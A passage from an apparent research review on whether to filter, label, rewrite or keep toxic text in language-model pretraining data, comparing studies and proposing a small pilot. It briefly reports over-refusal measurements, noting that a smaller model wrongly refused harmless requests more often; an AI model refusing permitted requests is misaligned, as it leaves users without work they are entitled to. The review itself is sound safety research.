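O'Brien and colleagues came closer to that when they retested two Safety Pretraining models and found that filtering gave much less protection than it did against biological knowledge. But the subject of the filter was only one of many differences. The Safety Pretraining models had 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion for the models filtered for biological knowledge, and the training text, instruction tuning and attacks also differed.

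The results on timing fit the rest of the evidence. When Rathi and Radford delayed loss masking until 40% of the way through pretraining, it became about ten times less effective, because the model had already learned some medicine. With safety examples, a later start sometimes gave better results. *DETER* (2026), which slows a model's learning of a chosen subject during pretraining, separates the goal of keeping knowledge out of a model and making it hard to add later from the goal of making safe behaviour last.

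## What do the findings imply for designing a base model?

A developer who controls how a model runs can leave a moderate amount of toxic text in its pretraining data and correct the model later. A developer who publishes the weights should probably filter that text out, because some users will run the model without the correction. Few developers have a reason to add toxic text, since an ordinary web corpus already contains about as much as the best mixture in the 4chan experiment. The evidence comes mostly from small models, so anyone planning a large training run should run a pilot first.

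This advice is about toxic wording. For getting a model to refuse harmful requests, there is better evidence for adding explanations and refusals to the training data than for any particular way of handling raw toxic text.

### Who will run the model?

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can apply the correction to every request, so toxicity after correction matters most. On that measure, the 4chan experiment supports including some toxic text in the corpus.

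If the company also lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, it keeps part of that control. Li, Tang and colleagues designed their safety verdicts for this situation, assuming attackers who can submit prompts and training data but have no direct access to the weights. The company can therefore add the safety examples and fixed prompt format that the method depends on.

A developer who publishes the weights loses that control. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) argues that open-weight developers can't place safeguards between the model and the user, so their safety work must start with filtering the data. This holds for prompts, steering and output filters, but less so for DPO and other fine-tuning, whose effects are in the weights that users download. The case for filtering is therefore stronger when a developer also releases the base model than when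 only the post-trained version is public. Even then, later fine-tuning can undo part of the detoxification. In the 4chan experiment, the clean model became the better choice on RealToxicityPrompts once about a quarter of use went without weak steering.

### Which post-training will follow?

Toxic pretraining text helped a lot with prompting, steering and DPO on general feedback data, but barely with supervised fine-tuning. When Coalson and colleagues used DPO with explicit pairs of toxic and polite text, the model pretrained on filtered data still did better. Pretraining on filtered data is also an advantage when using output filters and separately trained scorers.

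Large developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used it in the safety training of Beam, an open-weight model built mainly for coding and reasoning. The company fine-tuned a copy of the model on worked examples of reasoning about safety, then rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company then trained the final model to imitate both this copy and a second one trained on other tasks.

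None of the experiments on toxic pretraining text used reinforcement learning. A model that recognises abuse easily might learn faster from rewards for avoiding it, or a model that seldom writes abuse might need so little correction that any difference in learning speed wouldn't matter. A developer who plans to detoxify a model with reinforcement learning can't assume the gain that Li and colleagues measured for steering.

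### How much toxic text does the corpus already hold?

The percentages in the 4chan experiment refer to forum posts, most of which don't count as toxic. The mixture with 10% forum posts contained about 4% toxic text. By the same conversion, the tested range of 0% to 25% forum posts corresponds to roughly 0.5% to 10% toxic text.

A developer can use these converted figures as a rough guide:

- With less than 1% toxic text, a corpus resembles the experiment's clean one. Loosening the filter might make later steering work better.
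- Between about 2% and 6%, the corpus is already in the range where steered models did best, so there is no case for adding more.
- Above 10%, it is outside anything the experiment tested, and a mild filter is the safer choice. Web text can reach this level, since a cut-off of 0.5 removed 24% of one version of C4.

The conversion is good enough to tell 0.5% from 4%, but not 4% from 5%.

### Keep, label, rewrite or remove?

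| Option | Suits | Benefit | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove text above a cut-off and replace it with clean text | Public weights, especially a public base model | Less abuse from the start, and no safeguard for users to leave out | Loses text by and about minorities; a strict cut-off harms general ability | Strong for base models; mixed for models after detoxification |
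| Keep it as it is | A developer who runs the model and will prompt it, steer it or use DPO with general data | Better response to those methods; better recognition of abuse | More abuse whenever the correction is missing | Weak: one experiment with small models |
| Add more | The same developer, with an unusually clean corpus | Lower toxicity after light steering | As above, and the model also learns the style of the added text | Weak: the same experiment, which nobody has repeated |
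| Label it | A developer who controls every prompt | Toxicity probability of 11% in an 8.3-billion-parameter model | Anyone who writes the prompt can drop or reverse the label | Moderate: two research groups, both in 2023 |
| Rewrite it | A developer who wants to keep the facts and can pay for the rewriting | Compliance with harmful requests about 10 points lower | Blander text, and fewer real examples of abuse | Moderate for harmful requests; weak for toxicity |
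| Keep it, but penalise the model for predicting the worst tokens | A developer who can compute influence scores | Toxicity probability of 6.5% in a 1-billion-parameter model | Higher loss and extra computation | Weak to moderate: one study |

The rating for rewriting is low on toxicity because Shao and colleagues tested it only on models that had already finished pretraining.

Removing unwanted text can also hurt a model more than the table suggests if that text carries knowledge people need. In the artificial medical world that Li, Tang and colleagues built, the model with safety verdicts kept 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions, about 20 points more than the model that never saw a harmful side effect. That test concerned harmful requests. A toxicity filter would probably do less damage, because insults carry less useful information than side effects do.

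A developer can vary the treatment of toxic text by how toxic it is. Arnett and colleagues did this for Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text that consists mostly of old books and newspapers. Their classifier, Celadon, scores each text from 0 to 3 on five scales: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence. A language model rewrites texts that total 7 or more. Texts that total 4 to 6, or score 3 on one scale and 0 on the others, get a content warning that explains why they may be harmful. Other texts stay unchanged. They chose lenient thresholds because public-domain text is scarce and a filter designed for the web works poorly on it. The web classifier they tried gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words like "army".

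*Common Corpus* (2025) confirms that the project ran Celadon on the text before the collection's release. The project has published the classifier, its training data and the rewriting prompts, so outsiders can check the filter or change its thresholds. But Arnett and colleagues tested only how well Celadon reproduces a larger model's ratings. They didn't train a language model on the treated text, so the effect of the warnings and rewrites on a model's toxicity is unknown.

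Reflection AI gives less detail about Beam. It filtered out "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual or graphic material, and removed sensitive personal information. In describing this step, it doesn't give a cut-off or say how much text it removed. It plans to use separate detectors for individual harms.

Neither filter targets toxicity as the Perspective API defines it. The people who rated Celadon's first examples deliberately ignored slurs and offensive words and looked for bias and violence instead. An angry thread about parking would probably pass both filters.

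### When in training should it appear?

Labels work best from the start of pretraining, and Korbak and colleagues' models that were given them only in the last tenth never caught up. For unlabelled toxic text, the nearest evidence comes from work on text about misbehaving AI, which found that adding such text near the end of pretraining left models worse behaved after post-training. A developer who keeps toxic text should therefore spread it through training or put it early.

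Some developers already change their data near the end of pretraining. *Apertus* (2025), a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens and switched to its highest-quality sources after 13.5 trillion. A developer could also leave toxic text out of that last tenth. This should lower the base model's toxicity, since further training on clean web text made GPT-2 considerably less toxic. But nobody has tested whether the model would stay as easy to steer.

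The best time to introduce explanations and refusals about harmful requests depends on how the model generates text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models trained on them from the start or after 20% of training were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

### How far are the experiments from current practice?

Most of the studies behind this advice trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 to 600 billion tokens. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. That token count is about 40 times the top of that range and more than 900 times the most used in the 4chan experiment. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token.

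When a corpus contains trillions of tokens, a filter can hardly prevent a model from learning what abuse looks like. Beam's corpus contains 13.7 trillion tokens before repeats. If 4% of such a corpus were toxic and a filter caught 99% of that, about 5.5 billion toxic tokens would remain, around six times as many as in the 4chan experiment's 10% mixture. If the number of toxic examples matters more than their share of the corpus, as it seems to for factual knowledge, a large developer can filter without making later steering harder.

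The best mixture may also change with model size. Reflection AI sorted English web text into 20 tiers by quality and trained models of several sizes on the top few. The smallest models did best with only the top three tiers and the largest with the top six, and the company kept nine for Beam, which is far larger than any of these test models. Quality isn't the same as the absence of toxicity, but if the best quality cut-off changes this much among the test models, there is little reason to expect the 10% figure to hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

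The results of post-training also vary with model size. When Reflection AI applied the same safety training to a 100-billion-parameter model and a 501-billion-parameter one, the larger model wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often but was slightly worse at refusing harmful ones. Its loss, however, followed the trend the company had fitted to small models. A pilot can therefore predict how much a filter will reduce general ability more reliably than it can predict how toxic the model will be after detoxification.

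### What is the cheapest useful pilot?

The cheapest pilot compares two corpora, the developer's own and a filtered version of it, with two training runs on each. It has five steps:

1. Score a random sample of 100,000 documents with an open toxicity classifier. Celadon does this in about five minutes on one H100 GPU, though a developer with web text should choose a classifier made for it. If 4% of the corpus is toxic, the sampling error is only about 0.06 percentage points.
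2. Draw 25 billion tokens from the corpus. Make a second copy in which clean documents replace those above the cut-off, so that both models train on the same amount of text.
3. Pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters twice on each copy, with different random seeds.
4. Apply the post-training planned for the real model, at three or more strengths, and record the loss on ordinary text each time.
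5. Measure toxicity before the correction, after it, and again after fine-tuning on harmless data. Use a classifier that had no part in the filtering, and test harmful requests separately.

At the 4chan experiment's rate, the four runs would take up to 768 GPU-hours. Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million GPU-hours on newer hardware, roughly 4,000 times as many. A smaller model would take even less compute, but Reflection AI found little signal in test models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

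To choose between the corpora, the developer should estimate the share of use that will go uncorrected and use it to weight each model's toxicity before and after correction. The developer should compare the corrected scores at the same loss. If the gap between the models is smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same model, it is too small to settle the choice, and the developer should filter lightly or not at all, depending on whether the weights will be public.

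If the unfiltered corpus gives better results, a second round should test whether its advantage holds in a larger model. A reasonable next size is the one the Apertus team used to test each of its design changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Judging by the timing study's runs, this would take roughly 800 GPU-hours per model. This round could also add a corpus with labelled text and one with a clean final tenth. If the advantage shrinks between the two sizes, the developer should expect little of it to remain at full scale.

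A large developer may already train a series of small models to test other changes, and can add the filtered corpus to that series. Reflection AI uses such a series to turn a change in loss into a change in computing cost. It fits a curve to the ordinary models' losses,

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computation spent on training and a, b and c are fitted constants. It then finds how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the changed model's loss, and divides that by what the changed model used. Suppose a filtered model used 100 units of computation to reach a loss that the ordinary recipe reaches with 92. Its efficiency is 0.92, so the filter wastes 8% of the training budget. Reflection AI treats changes of less than 5% as noise, so this one would count as a real cost, which the developer can weigh against the drop in toxicity.
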